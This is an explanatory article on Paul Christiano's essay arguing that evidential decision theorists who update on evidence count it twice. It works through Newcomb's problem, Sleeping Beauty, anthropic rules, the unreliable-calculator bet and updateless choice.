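# Christiano's "EDT with updating double counts" and the case for updatelessness

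## Evidential decision theory, updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem

"EDT with updating double counts" is a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the online forum LessWrong. Christiano argues that an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and also updates on the evidence before choosing can count the same evidence twice and so accept bad bets. He proposes calculating from prior probabilities instead. He draws on two older debates, one about choices that are evidence of things they do not cause, and the other about what to believe when several people, or several moments in one person's life, share the same evidence.

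### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your choosing it. For each act *a*, the agent adds up P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over the possible outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the act and U(*o*) is its utility. The main rival is causal decision theory (CDT), the rule that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. A CDT agent lists the possible states of everything the act cannot influence, assigns each state a probability, and considers what the act would cause in each.

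In most everyday decisions the two rules lead to the same act. They lead to different acts in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) presents the problem with the usual payoffs. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a powerful predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

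An EDT agent expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, so it takes one. A CDT agent takes both, because its choice can no longer change what is in the boxes and taking both brings an extra $1,000 whatever they contain. The two can disagree even when the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right 75% of the time, taking one box has an evidential expected value of $750,000, against $251,000 for taking both.

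### Updating and updateless choice

Updating means replacing prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on what you have observed. After observing E, the new probability of a proposition A is P(A and E) / P(E). For example, someone who learns that a fair die landed on an even number raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

A judgement is *ex ante* if someone makes it from the standpoint before any observation. An updateless agent chooses from that standpoint, using prior rather than updated probabilities to decide what to do on a given observation. Usually this makes no difference to the choice. If an act matters only in worlds where the agent observes E, and only once in each of them, updating divides the probabilities of all those worlds by the same number, P(E), so the ranking of the acts does not change.

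Updating and updateless agents choose differently in counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent who sees heads and updates gives the tails world a probability of zero, so it expects paying to lose $100 and refuses. An updateless agent pays because, before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

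Wei Dai (2009) proposed the approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* and used this case as an example. *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that the name "updateless decision theory" came later. Dai pictures the agent as a program that receives an input, containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output. The program works out how every possible world it cares about would go if it returned each output on this input, then picks the output with the best result overall. Worlds that the output cannot change do not affect the comparison, so the program does not need to set their probabilities to zero.

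Such a program can still act as if it learns from experience. In another of Dai's examples, it must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The policy with the best average logarithmic score gives red a probability equal to the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is the same probability that updating would give.

### Sleeping Beauty

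The Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought into the debate in 2000, concerns an observation that one person may make more than once. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and a drug erases her memory of the Monday awakening. Beauty knows all this in advance, but nothing in the room shows her what day it is. The problem is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

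Halfers, among them the philosopher David Lewis, answer 1/2. Beauty gave heads that probability on Sunday, and she knew she would wake at least once, so she seems to learn nothing about the coin when she wakes. Thirders answer 1/3 because, if researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all awakenings would follow heads.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, lays out Elga's own argument for 1/3, which does not rely on repetition. If the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday feel alike to Beauty, so she should think them equally likely. Now suppose she learns it is Monday. The researchers could just as well toss the coin that night, and a fair coin has an even chance of heads, so heads-Monday and tails-Monday are equally likely too. All three possible awakenings then have the same probability, and only one of them happens if the coin lands heads, so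 the probability of heads is 1/3.

These answers rest on general rules about what you should infer from the fact that you are the one making an observation. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) defines these rules compactly. In Beauty's case, each awakening counts as a separate observer.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each possible world by how many observers in it have your evidence. The tails world contains two awakenings with Beauty's evidence and the heads world contains one, so under SIA she assigns heads a probability of 1/3, which is the thirder position.

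Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you weight each possible world by the share of its observers, within a chosen reference class, who have your evidence, so the answer depends on the class. If the class contains only Beauty's awakenings in the experiment, the share is 100% on both heads and tails, and Beauty is a halfer. If it also includes M other observers, none of whom has Beauty's evidence, the shares become 1/(M+1) on heads and 2/(M+2) on tails, and the probability of heads is (M+2)/(3M+4). With a hundred other observers, that is about 0.336, so SSA with a very wide class gives nearly the thirder's answer of 1/3.

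Under minimal updating, you rule out only the worlds in which nobody has your evidence. This is SSA with the smallest reference class. Someone has Beauty's evidence whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she rules out nothing and her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

A halfer of this kind can change her probability for heads because of an apparently irrelevant detail. In Michael Titelbaum's variant, "Technicolor Beauty", a second fair coin determines whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. Conitzer (2015) works through the standard halfer's reasoning in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. A Beauty who sees red can rule out the world where the first coin landed heads and Monday's paper is blue. Three equally likely worlds remain, and the first coin landed heads in only one, so her probability for heads falls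 to 1/3. Briggs counts this instability against halfing.

### One bet, four agents

A bet shows how these beliefs interact with the choice between EDT and CDT. Each time Beauty wakes, a bookmaker offers her the same bet, which wins her 1 if the coin landed tails and loses her *k* if heads. She wants to make as much money in total as possible. How large can *k* be before she should refuse?

Judged ex ante, on Sunday, a policy of always accepting wins 2 on tails, because Beauty bets twice, and loses *k* on heads, because she bets once. Its expected value is ½ × 2 − ½ × *k*, which is positive if *k* is below 2. An updateless Beauty uses the same calculation when she wakes. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 forum post, describes this attitude by saying that until you learn whether it is Monday or Tuesday, "you think it's both".

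If Beauty updates on being awake, her decision depends on her credence in tails and on which bets she counts when evaluating her choice. Her credence in tails is 1/2 if she is a halfer and 2/3 if she is a thirder. If she follows CDT, she counts only the present bet, because whatever she does on the other day adds the same amount to the value of accepting and of refusing.

If Beauty follows EDT, she notices that she has the same evidence, desires and way of deciding on the other day, so her choice on one day is evidence of her choice on the other. If she accepts now and the coin landed tails, she accepts both times and wins 2.

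| Agent | Credence in tails | Gain counted on tails | Expected value of accepting | Largest acceptable *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 − *k*/2 | 1 |
| Thirder with CDT | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 − *k*/3 | 2 |
| Halfer with EDT | 1/2 | 2 | 1 − *k*/2 | 2 |
| Thirder with EDT | 2/3 | 2 | 4/3 − *k*/3 | 4 |

(At the largest acceptable *k* the agent is indifferent. For CDT the table gives the difference between accepting and refusing.)

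The thirder with CDT and the halfer with EDT both stop accepting at the ex ante threshold for *k*. The halfer with CDT is too cautious. At *k* = 1.5 she values accepting at −0.25 and refuses, although a policy of accepting would earn her an average of 0.25 per experiment. The thirder with EDT accepts too readily. At *k* = 3 she expects to gain 1/3, so she accepts every time she wakes and loses an average of 0.5 per experiment.

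More awakenings make the error worse. If the researchers wake Beauty *n* times on tails, the four limits become 1, *n*, *n* and *n*². With ten awakenings, a thirder who follows EDT would risk up to 100 on heads, even though the ex ante limit is 10.

### Why Briggs pairs thirding with CDT and halfing with EDT

Briggs generalized this pattern in a thesis chapter that appeared as the paper "Putting a Value on Beauty" in 2010. Let P(W) be the probability of a world W before any adjustment for the number of awakenings in it, N(W) the number of awakenings, and X(W) the payoff of a single bet there. The thirder multiplies the probability of each world by N(W) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If she follows CDT, she accepts the bet when the sum of P(W) × N(W) × X(W) over all worlds is positive, since the rescaling cannot change its sign. The halfer leaves P(W) unchanged, but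 if she follows EDT, she multiplies the payoff by N(W) because she expects to bet the same way at each awakening, and so she arrives at the same sum.

The number of awakenings in a world, N(W), can affect a decision through the agent's beliefs or through the payoff. A thirder who follows EDT counts it in both, and so weights each world by the square of N(W), while a halfer who follows CDT counts it in neither.

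Briggs uses the result to determine which agents are vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss even though the agent finds each one acceptable when it is offered. Agents of the two well-matched kinds are immune, and each of the others is vulnerable. The proof assumes that Beauty is certain to bet the same way at awakenings she cannot tell apart, that her choice is no evidence about the coin, and that a bet brings her nothing beyond its stated payoff. Conitzer points out that the proof also tacitly assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes, which is false in Technicolor Beauty.

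Parts of the pairing are older. Briggs credits Frank Arntzenius with observing in 2002 that a halfer would accept the bets in one sure-loss argument against halfing only if she also followed CDT. Cooper and colleagues credit Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein with showing in 1997 that the ex ante optimal policy is compatible with combining thirding and CDT when the only agents who depend on your choice are exact copies.

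In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proves that a thirder with CDT is guaranteed to maximise her ex ante expected payout in additive games, where her action at one awakening affects neither her later situation nor the value of her other actions. Beauty's bet on the coin is additive. Conitzer also describes a non-additive game in which Beauty always wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it all three times.

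Suppose Beauty follows CDT and expects her choices on the other two days to match each other. If she pressed Left on both, pressing Right now raises the total from $200 to $300. If she pressed Right on both, it raises the total from $0 to $100. So she presses Right every time and collects $100, although pressing Left every time would have earned her $200. No coin is involved, and halfers and thirders agree about every probability in the game. She does worse because she fails to coordinate her choices across days, so a poor payout is not always a sign of mistaken beliefs.

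Cooper and colleagues extend the pairing of CDT with thirding to Newcomb-like problems, under certain conditions. Suppose the predictor who is right 75% of the time works by tossing a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. Counting the simulation, the agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as Beauty does, so a thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation. According to CDT, taking one box then gains 1/3 × $1,000,000 and costs 2/3 × $1,000, so the agent takes one box for a net advantage of about $332,667. This is two-thirds of the ex ante advantage of $499,000.

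If the predictor's behaviour varies continuously with the agent's policy, a series of simulation models can approximate the problem. If it is also differentiable, a single assignment of beliefs is enough. The method can fail when the behaviour changes discontinuously, and Cooper and colleagues find such problems in which no reasonable beliefs about one's own location reconcile CDT with the ex ante optimum.

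Six years before Christiano's essay, Conitzer gave a small example, due to an anonymous reviewer, of combining thirding with EDT, and remarked that the number of awakenings "occurs twice" in the agent's calculation. Christiano suspected that philosophers already knew the point, and for Sleeping Beauty, where the number of awakenings differs between heads and tails, they did. Christiano had not previously noticed that the same double counting arises when every possible world contains equally many observers and only the proportion who see a given result differs, as in a bet on the output of an unreliable calculator.

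## The calculator bet and the double count

Christiano's example is a bet on a mathematical statement X that is hard to check by hand, such as "139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159" (meaning that some square number leaves a remainder of 139926 when divided by 314159). You initially assign X a probability of 50%. You then consult a calculator that corrupts its answer at random 1% of the time, and it displays "true". At what odds should you be willing to bet on X?

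Christiano's answer is 99 to 1, the odds that match a probability of 99%. An EDT agent who updates on the display may accept odds of almost 10,000 to 1, as if the probability were 99.99%.

### The assumptions

The higher figure depends on four assumptions:

- The agent has impartial values. Its utility is the total amount of money that all its copies earn, whoever receives it.
- The universe is so big that many copies of the agent face exactly this decision. Christiano finds this plausible for several reasons, the best being interpretations of quantum mechanics without collapse, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the world.
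- The agent treats uncertainty about mathematics in the same way as uncertainty about empirical facts.
- The agent updates on its observations before it calculates expected utilities.

Christiano uses a mathematical statement because it is true for every copy or for none, so all the copies who bet on X win or lose together. If each copy instead tossed its own coin and bet on heads when a 99% reliable sensor reported heads, about half the copies would bet and 99% of those would win. An updating EDT agent would then accept odds of at most 99 to 1. An empirical statement also works if it concerns something all the copies share, such as the value of a cosmological constant.

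### The arithmetic

A bookmaker offers a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. For someone who bets alone and is 99% confident that X is true, the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

Now suppose N copies of the agent each consult their own calculator. If X is true, 0.99N of them read "true", and if X is false, 0.01N do. The copies who read "true" all make the same decision, so if the agent bets, they all bet. Together they gain $0.99N if X is true and lose $1,000 × 0.01N = $10N if it is false. If they refuse, they neither gain nor lose anything. Christiano leaves aside any correlation with copies who read "false".

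| Probabilities used | Contribution if X is true | Contribution if X is false | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated (99% and 1%) | 0.99 × $0.99N | 0.01 × −$10N | about +$0.88N |
| Prior (50% and 50%) | 0.5 × $0.99N | 0.5 × −$10N | about −$4.5N |

The updating agent accepts. Judged before anyone reads a calculator, the policy of accepting loses about $4.50 per copy.

If the bet wins $1 when X is true and loses $*L* when it is false, the updating agent breaks even when 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.01 × 0.01 × *L*, which gives *L* = 9,801. An agent that evaluates the bet from the prior breaks even when 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5 × 0.01 × *L*, which gives *L* = 99. An agent that bet at 9,801 to 1 would lose an average of about $48.50 per copy.

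For a prior probability *p* and a calculator of reliability *r*, the limits are:

- from the prior: *L* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *r*/(1 − *r*)
- with updating: *L* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*r*/(1 − *r*))²

Both formulas include the prior odds once, but the strength of the evidence, *r*/(1 − *r*), appears once in the ex ante limit and is squared in the updating agent's limit. With even prior odds and a calculator that is right 60% of the time, the two limits are 1.5 and 2.25. At 90% they are 9 and 81, so the error grows as the calculator improves.

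### Where the evidence enters twice

According to Christiano, the agent uses the display twice. It first uses it to raise the probability of X from 50% to 99%. It uses it again when it works out how many copies would have seen the same thing, and so would make the same choice, if X were true (0.99N) or false (0.01N). Those numbers already favour X by 99 to 1.

Christiano keeps the count of copies because it follows from EDT and impartial values, just as a Sleeping Beauty who follows EDT counts both of the bets she makes if the coin lands tails. Refusing to add up the results for all the copies would mean giving up EDT.

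So Christiano drops the change in belief instead. He argues that the usual reasons for updating are reasons to bet in a certain way, and that counting the copies already leads to the right bet. In *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, a collection of notes and replies on LessWrong that discussed the calculator bet in 2026, Finnveden calls such mistakes "surely-avoidable accounting errors".

### The same number of observers in every world

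The calculator bet rules out SIA's preference for worlds with more observers as the explanation for Sleeping Beauty's bad bets, because there are N observers whether X is true or false. Under SIA, the agent compares 0.99N observers with 0.01N. Under SSA, with all the copies as the reference class, it compares shares of 99% and 1%. Both rules give X a probability of 99%, and an EDT agent who follows either one bets at odds of up to 9,801 to 1.

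Minimal updating gives the ex ante answer. In a large universe, some copies of the agent see "true" even if X is false, so the agent can't rule out either possibility. It leaves the probability of X at 50%, counts the copies, and arrives at odds of 99 to 1.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a similar problem in 2009, also with a fixed number of observers. A binary digit of pi, unknown to the agent, replaces the coin. If the digit is 1, 18 copies of the agent wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. A copy who wakes in a green room and updates assigns 90% probability to the digit being 1.

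Yudkowsky then asks every copy in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He does so only if they all agree. The copies' total payoff is then 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 if the digit is 1, and 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 if it is 0. With the updated probabilities, the expected payoff of agreeing is 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60. With the probabilities from before the experiment, it is 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20.

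Yudkowsky at first suspected that the agent was counting its green-room copies twice, but found that the conflict remains when the agent cares only about paperclips. When everyone in a green room agrees, the experimenter creates one paperclip if the digit is 1 and destroys three if it is 0. The expected value of agreeing is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 paperclips after updating and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 before updating.

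Updating adds one factor too many both in this version and in the calculator bet. In this version, the number of green rooms doesn't affect the payoff, so it shouldn't affect the decision, but updating counts it once. In the calculator bet, each copy places its own bet, so the number of copies should count once, but updating counts it twice.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy might take only a share of the responsibility, 1/18 for the paperclip gained and 1/2 for the three destroyed. Agreeing is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 × 1 − 0.1 × 1/2 × 3 = −0.1, so the agent refuses. In the calculator bet, the same division would make each copy responsible only for its own stake, which gives the lone bettor's −$9.01 again. Bostrom's suggestion removes the double count by cancelling the count of copies, while Christiano drops the update instead.

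Yudkowsky's problem also arises without copying people. A commenter called Psy-Kosh replaced the rooms with two buckets of marbles, one holding 18 green and 2 red, the other 2 green and 18 red. Twenty people, who may discuss strategy beforehand, empty one of the buckets by drawing one marble each, and those who draw green face the same offer. Anyone who draws green should apparently be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green, yet the group does better if it agrees in advance to refuse the offer.

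### How many copies it takes

A lone agent who updates doesn't double count, because its odds stop at 99 to 1. The error grows with the number of copies. Suppose there are N copies whose calculators err independently. An agent who reads "true" expects 1 + 0.99(N − 1) copies, counting itself, to have read "true" if X is true, and 1 + 0.01(N − 1) if X is false. It multiplies its updated odds of 99 to 1 by the ratio of these numbers.

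| Copies in all | Limit with updating | Ex ante limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 195 | 99 |
| 12 | 1,060 | 99 |
| 100 | 4,926 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 8,918 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 9,801 | 99 |

The case requires people whose decisions match, but twelve copies are enough to make the $1,000 bet look attractive. This bears on a complaint in Finnveden's thread that intuitions about the case are unreliable because nobody has lived among vast numbers of copies.

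The double count also requires the errors to differ between copies. If one fault affected every calculator, either all N copies would read "true" or none would. The agent would then count N bettors whether X was true or false, and updating would give odds of 99 to 1. A commenter on Christiano's essay made the related point that whether 99% of copies see the right answer depends on the kind of multiverse and on whether the calculator's randomness is classical or quantum.

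### Selfish agents and imperfect copies

An agent who cares only about its own winnings counts one bet whether X is true or false. If it updates, it values the $1,000 bet at −$9.01 and refuses. If it still assigned X a probability of 50% after reading the display, it would accept nothing worse than even odds, and the calculator would be useless to it. A selfish agent can still reach 99 to 1 from the prior by choosing a policy before it reads the display, because it then weights each outcome by its chance of reading "true", which is 99% if X is true and 1% if X is false.

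DiGiovanni notes in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that Christiano says he is assuming impartiality but gives no argument against updating for agents who aren't impartial. CDT agents are in much the same position as selfish ones, since they too count only their own bet. When a commenter asked why the essay singled out EDT, a reply described the argument as applying to updating in all non-causal decision theories, and added that CDT agents who have made no commitments need to update to behave sensibly.

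DiGiovanni also considers people who share your evidence but may not decide as you do, perhaps because of unconscious differences. Ten people sit in separate cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $(1 + *C*) on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the coin flip, the expected value to the group of a policy of accepting is ½(1 + *C*) − ½ × 10, so *C* must be at least 9 for the group to avoid an expected loss.

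A person who updates minimally keeps heads at 1/2, because somebody wears a red jacket either way. If she is sure that all ten decide alike, she counts ten losses on tails and gets the right threshold, 9. If she thinks her choice reveals nothing about theirs, she counts only one loss and accepts whenever *C* is above 0. Someone who updates considers tails ten times as likely as heads, so she gets 9 if she thinks the choices are uncorrelated. DiGiovanni writes that an agent who declines to update in order to avoid double counting can "fail to single-count".

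Weak correlation alone does not stop the updating agent from double counting in Christiano's huge universe. If only a tenth of the copies who read "true" followed the agent's choice, the two counts of correlated copies would fall to about 0.099N and 0.001N, but their ratio would still be 99 to 1.

### Copies who read "false"

One commenter on the essay defends the double count. The commenter argues that the number of copies who bet along with you is a real effect of your decision, so an EDT agent should include it after updating. To show what the copies contribute, the commenter imagines that everyone bets if you do, and that those who read "true" bet on X while those who read "false" bet against it.

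At Christiano's stakes, 99% of the copies then win $1 and 1% lose $1,000, for a total of −$9.01N whether X is true or false. Your probability for X therefore no longer matters, and the break-even odds are 99 to 1. The commenter points out that the original bet leaves out the copies who would lose when X is true and those who would win when X is false. The commenter counts this as a real improvement in value.

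Under the prior, removing half of the bets only halves the expected loss, from −$9.01N to about −$4.5N. The remaining bets have an expected gain only if the agent weights the world where X is true by 99% before counting the copies there, and that weighting is the step in dispute.

Another commenter instead attributes the problem to ignoring the copies who read "false". With a prior of 50%, their situation mirrors yours, and an altruist should care about every copy whose behaviour is predictable. Counting those copies solves the problem for the updating agent if the bookmaker offers both groups matching bets and their choices are correlated. It fails if the bookmaker approaches only the copies who read "true", because the others then have no bet to accept or refuse, and accepting seems to be worth $0.88N again.

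A participant in Finnveden's thread proposes a broader fix, based on the idea that your choice is also evidence about how similar beings elsewhere bet on questions they know nothing about. Suppose there is one other experiment of the same size, about an unrelated statement Y. You have learned nothing about Y, so you value a policy of accepting bets on it at about −$4.5N, which outweighs the $0.88N you expect from your own experiment. If the stakes in both experiments vary together, the limit falls from 9,801 to about 289. With ten other experiments it is about 118, and it approaches 99 as the number grows.

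Finnveden agrees that this may be right but finds it unsatisfying, because most decisions only happen to be small compared with the universe around them. If a decision were important enough and shared widely enough, EDT might recommend making an exception for it and double counting in full. The participant replies that this would happen only in an extreme situation. That makes the bad bet rare in practice but doesn't change the method of calculation.

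### One fact or two

The same thread contains a defence of 9,801 to 1 that does not depend on other bettors. In this version, one person has one calculator. If its answer is right, someone clones that person N times with 99% probability. If it is wrong, the probability of cloning is only 1%. A person who reads "true" learns that X is probably true and that there are probably many clones. The commenter considers odds of nearly 10,000 to 1 plainly correct here and sees no relevant difference from Christiano's case.

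The calculator bet and the cloning story differ in which policy is best before the reading. An agent facing Christiano's bet would do best to commit to 99 to 1, as noted in a reply in Finnveden's thread. In the cloning story, the ex ante value of accepting for large N is about 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01N × *L*, so the limit on *L* really is 9,801. The calculator's accuracy and the cloning are separate chances that each contribute a factor of 99, whereas in the calculator bet both factors come from the calculators' reliability alone.

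Minimal updating gives the right answer to both problems. In the cloning story there is only one display, so a person who reads "true" can rule out every world in which it read "false", and the probability of X rises to 99%. In Christiano's universe somebody reads "true" whether or not X is true, so the probability of X stays at 50%.

### Is the agent following EDT?

Another objection is that the calculation is not EDT. The objector says that EDT needs a utility for each combination of act and outcome, but this agent cares about copies in possible worlds with different outcomes. The agent could win $1,000 and still not know how much that was worth to it, because the value would depend on how likely it had been to win.

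Christiano replies that the calculation fits the ordinary definition of EDT, because the total money you and your copies earn is a function of the outcome. Another commenter adds that the copies live in different places within one big universe, so a single outcome can include all of them. This answers the objection for the calculator bet, because when X is true, the 0.99N winners all exist together, and their total winnings don't depend on what would have happened had X been false.

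### Learning the losing bet

Another commenter suggests that reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens behaviour followed by reward, could produce the double count without any explicit calculation. Identical copies of a learning algorithm play the calculator game repeatedly. They share a random seed, so they try the same actions at the same time, and each copy's reward is proportional to the total good done. In each round, chance decides whether only the copies who read "true" or only those who read "false" may bet.

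Suppose that copies who read "true" may bet at Christiano's stakes, and that X is true in half of these rounds. If X is true, 0.99N copies bet and each receives a reward of 0.99N. If X is false, only 0.01N copies bet and each receives −10N. Averaged over the copies who bet, the reward is 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N, or about +0.88N, which is also what the updating EDT agent calculates. Averaged over rounds, however, the group loses about 4.5N. The copies still learn to bet because only 1% of those who bet are in rounds where the bet loses.

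## What Christiano concludes about belief and updateless choice

Christiano draws a general conclusion from the calculator bet: EDT agents should not update before they calculate. The argument runs in four steps.

1. An impartial EDT agent with many copies, if it updates first, counts its evidence twice and takes bad bets.
2. Counting the copies is part of EDT, so an EDT agent has to keep it.
3. The usual justifications of updating support betting at certain odds. They give no reason to feed updated probabilities into EDT.
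4. The agent should therefore drop the update and calculate from the prior.

The third step needs the most support, and Christiano defends it by looking at what those justifications are.

### What the case for updating supports

One justification relies on counting observers. Across all possible worlds, weighted by prior probability, 99% of the observers who read "true" on the calculator are in worlds where X is true. A policy of betting on X therefore breaks even for these observers as a group at 99 to 1.

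The other justification uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) gives their history. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a Dutch book. David Lewis extended the method to changes of belief, proving that in certain natural learning situations anyone who follows a rule other than updating will also accept one. Paul Teller published Lewis's proof in 1973.

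Lewis's method produces a sure loss for someone who bets alone and plans to have a credence of only 90% in X after reading "true". Before she consults the calculator, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for $99 that pays $100 if X is true, with a full refund if the display reads "false". She thinks the price is fair because the probability of X given "true" is 99%. She also bets $4.50 at even odds that the display will read "true". If it reads "false", she gets her refund but loses the $4.50. If it reads "true", the bookmaker buys the ticket back for $90, her new valuation. She then loses $9 on the ticket and wins $4.50 on the side bet, so she is again down $4.50.

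To be safe, she must price the ticket at $99 after reading "true". An EDT agent with many copies who calculates from the prior already does this, because she bets at odds of 99 to 1, which is equivalent to a price of $99. An agent who updates before calculating values the ticket at about $99.99, so in the calculator bet her price departs from the conditional probability.

Christiano allows that the two justifications may also determine what "you" should expect to see next. But he denies that they determine what to expect in an observer-independent sense, which an impartial agent needs when it adds up everyone's winnings. He admits that updating can feel fundamental, and attributes this to having thoroughly absorbed the arguments about betting.

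The step depends on the claim that no other good justification exists. Christiano accepts that we can use principles such as simplicity to help choose the prior, and DiGiovanni asks in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* why we should not also use such principles to choose the update rule.

### Beliefs as outputs

People often use "belief" to mean the odds at which someone would bet. Christiano says that in this sense, an EDT agent's beliefs are the output of its calculation. In the calculator bet, the agent starts the calculation with a probability of 50% and ends up with betting odds of 99%.

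Bayes' theorem explains why the output looks like an updated probability. In each world *w*, a share P(E | *w*) of the N copies makes the observation E, and each of them receives the payoff *x*(*w*) from betting. The agent's expected total from the prior is

N × Σ P(*w*) × P(E | *w*) × *x*(*w*) = N × P(E) × Σ P(*w* | E) × *x*(*w*).

The sum on the right is what a lone bettor would calculate after updating, and the factor in front of it does not affect the choice. The EDT agent therefore bets as if it had updated, although it never changed the probability of any world.

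The observation still matters, because it determines whose choices the agent is making. In Finnveden's example, an agent that sees a blue sky keeps the worlds without blue skies in its prior, and asks which act would be best if everyone like it who has seen a blue sky took that act.

A belief in this sense can vary with the bet. In Yudkowsky's green and red rooms problem, suppose an agent in a green room calculates from the prior. If each copy in a green room places its own bet, the agent will bet on the digit at up to 9 to 1, which corresponds to a belief of 90%. If all the copies in green rooms decide together on a single prize of paperclips, the agent will bet at no more than even odds, which corresponds to 50%. Readers who want a belief to be one number describing the world will see this as a drawback of the view.

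Christiano compares updating to causal reasoning. An EDT agent takes an umbrella because, given everything else it knows about the weather, it is more likely to stay dry if it does. "Umbrellas keep the rain off" is a convenient summary of such probabilities, but causes play no separate role in EDT. Christiano suggests that updating and causal reasoning may both be essential to any practical method of deciding well, and that our intuitions about them are how such a method feels to creatures that evolved to use it. He offers no separate argument for this account of the intuitions.

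A participant in Finnveden's thread similarly guesses that causality will turn out to be "a helpful language" for describing which things are independent of each other, but thinks it quite possible that a mind with limited computing power needs causality as a basic ingredient to reason at all.

### The two buttons

If EDT agents should always calculate from the prior, EDT leaves no separate choice about whether to be updateless. Yet EDT and updateless decision theory seem to differ on some well-known problems. Christiano attributes the difference to values or identity, and introduces this idea with two cases.

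Someone splits you into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each copy has a button. If A presses it, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses it, nothing happens.

At first neither copy knows which one it is. A selfish EDT agent reasons that if it presses, the other copy presses too. It is then equally likely to be A and lose $1 or to be B and gain $2. Its expected gain is $0.50, so it presses. A selfish CDT agent would refuse, because its own press can only cost it money.

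Now suppose A sees the letter "A" and B sees the letter "B". B's action makes no difference. A's choice depends on whether A cares about B.

| EDT agent | Value of pressing before the letters | Value of pressing after seeing "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | +$0.50 | −$1 |
| Impartial | +$1 | +$1 |
| Selfish at the outset, then updateless | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |

The selfish agent stops pressing once it sees the letter, while the impartial agent has no reason to change its mind. The updateless agent still gives weight to the copy that saw something else, so Christiano describes updatelessness as a feature of preferences, in which the agent cares about all its copies whatever they observe.

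Christiano finds the case for becoming updateless clear and "relatively uninteresting" when seen this way. Any two people could gain by committing to value each other's welfare. A and B are unusually well placed to do so because they start out the same and the fair agreement is obvious. They have to make it before the letters appear, since afterwards B has nothing to offer A.

### Transparent Newcomb

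In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in one box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box after seeing the money in it. The other box holds $1,000.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent sees the million. An EDT agent who updates is certain that the money is there, so it compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. From the prior, and assuming that the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the larger box is empty, the policies compare as follows:

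- taking only the full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent disposed to take both boxes will find the larger one empty in most possible worlds. If the version who sees the million takes only one box, it gives up the $1,000, and the benefit goes to the versions in those other worlds. It is thus in A's position, and whether it should take one box depends on whether it cares about versions of itself who see something else. Christiano calls this part of the essay "dicier" than the part about updating, and in a later comment he says it is unclear whether selfish agents should be updateless in transparent Newcomb.

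Selfishness cannot explain every such case. Suppose A and B both simply want as much happiness as possible. If both exist, A presses, because B gains more than A loses. But if only one of them exists and you see the letter "A", pressing seems to give up a real dollar for someone who doesn't exist. (The essay has "B" here, but a commenter noticed that A is the one who stands to lose.) Counterfactual mugging has the same structure: you pay on heads for a reward that you receive only on tails.

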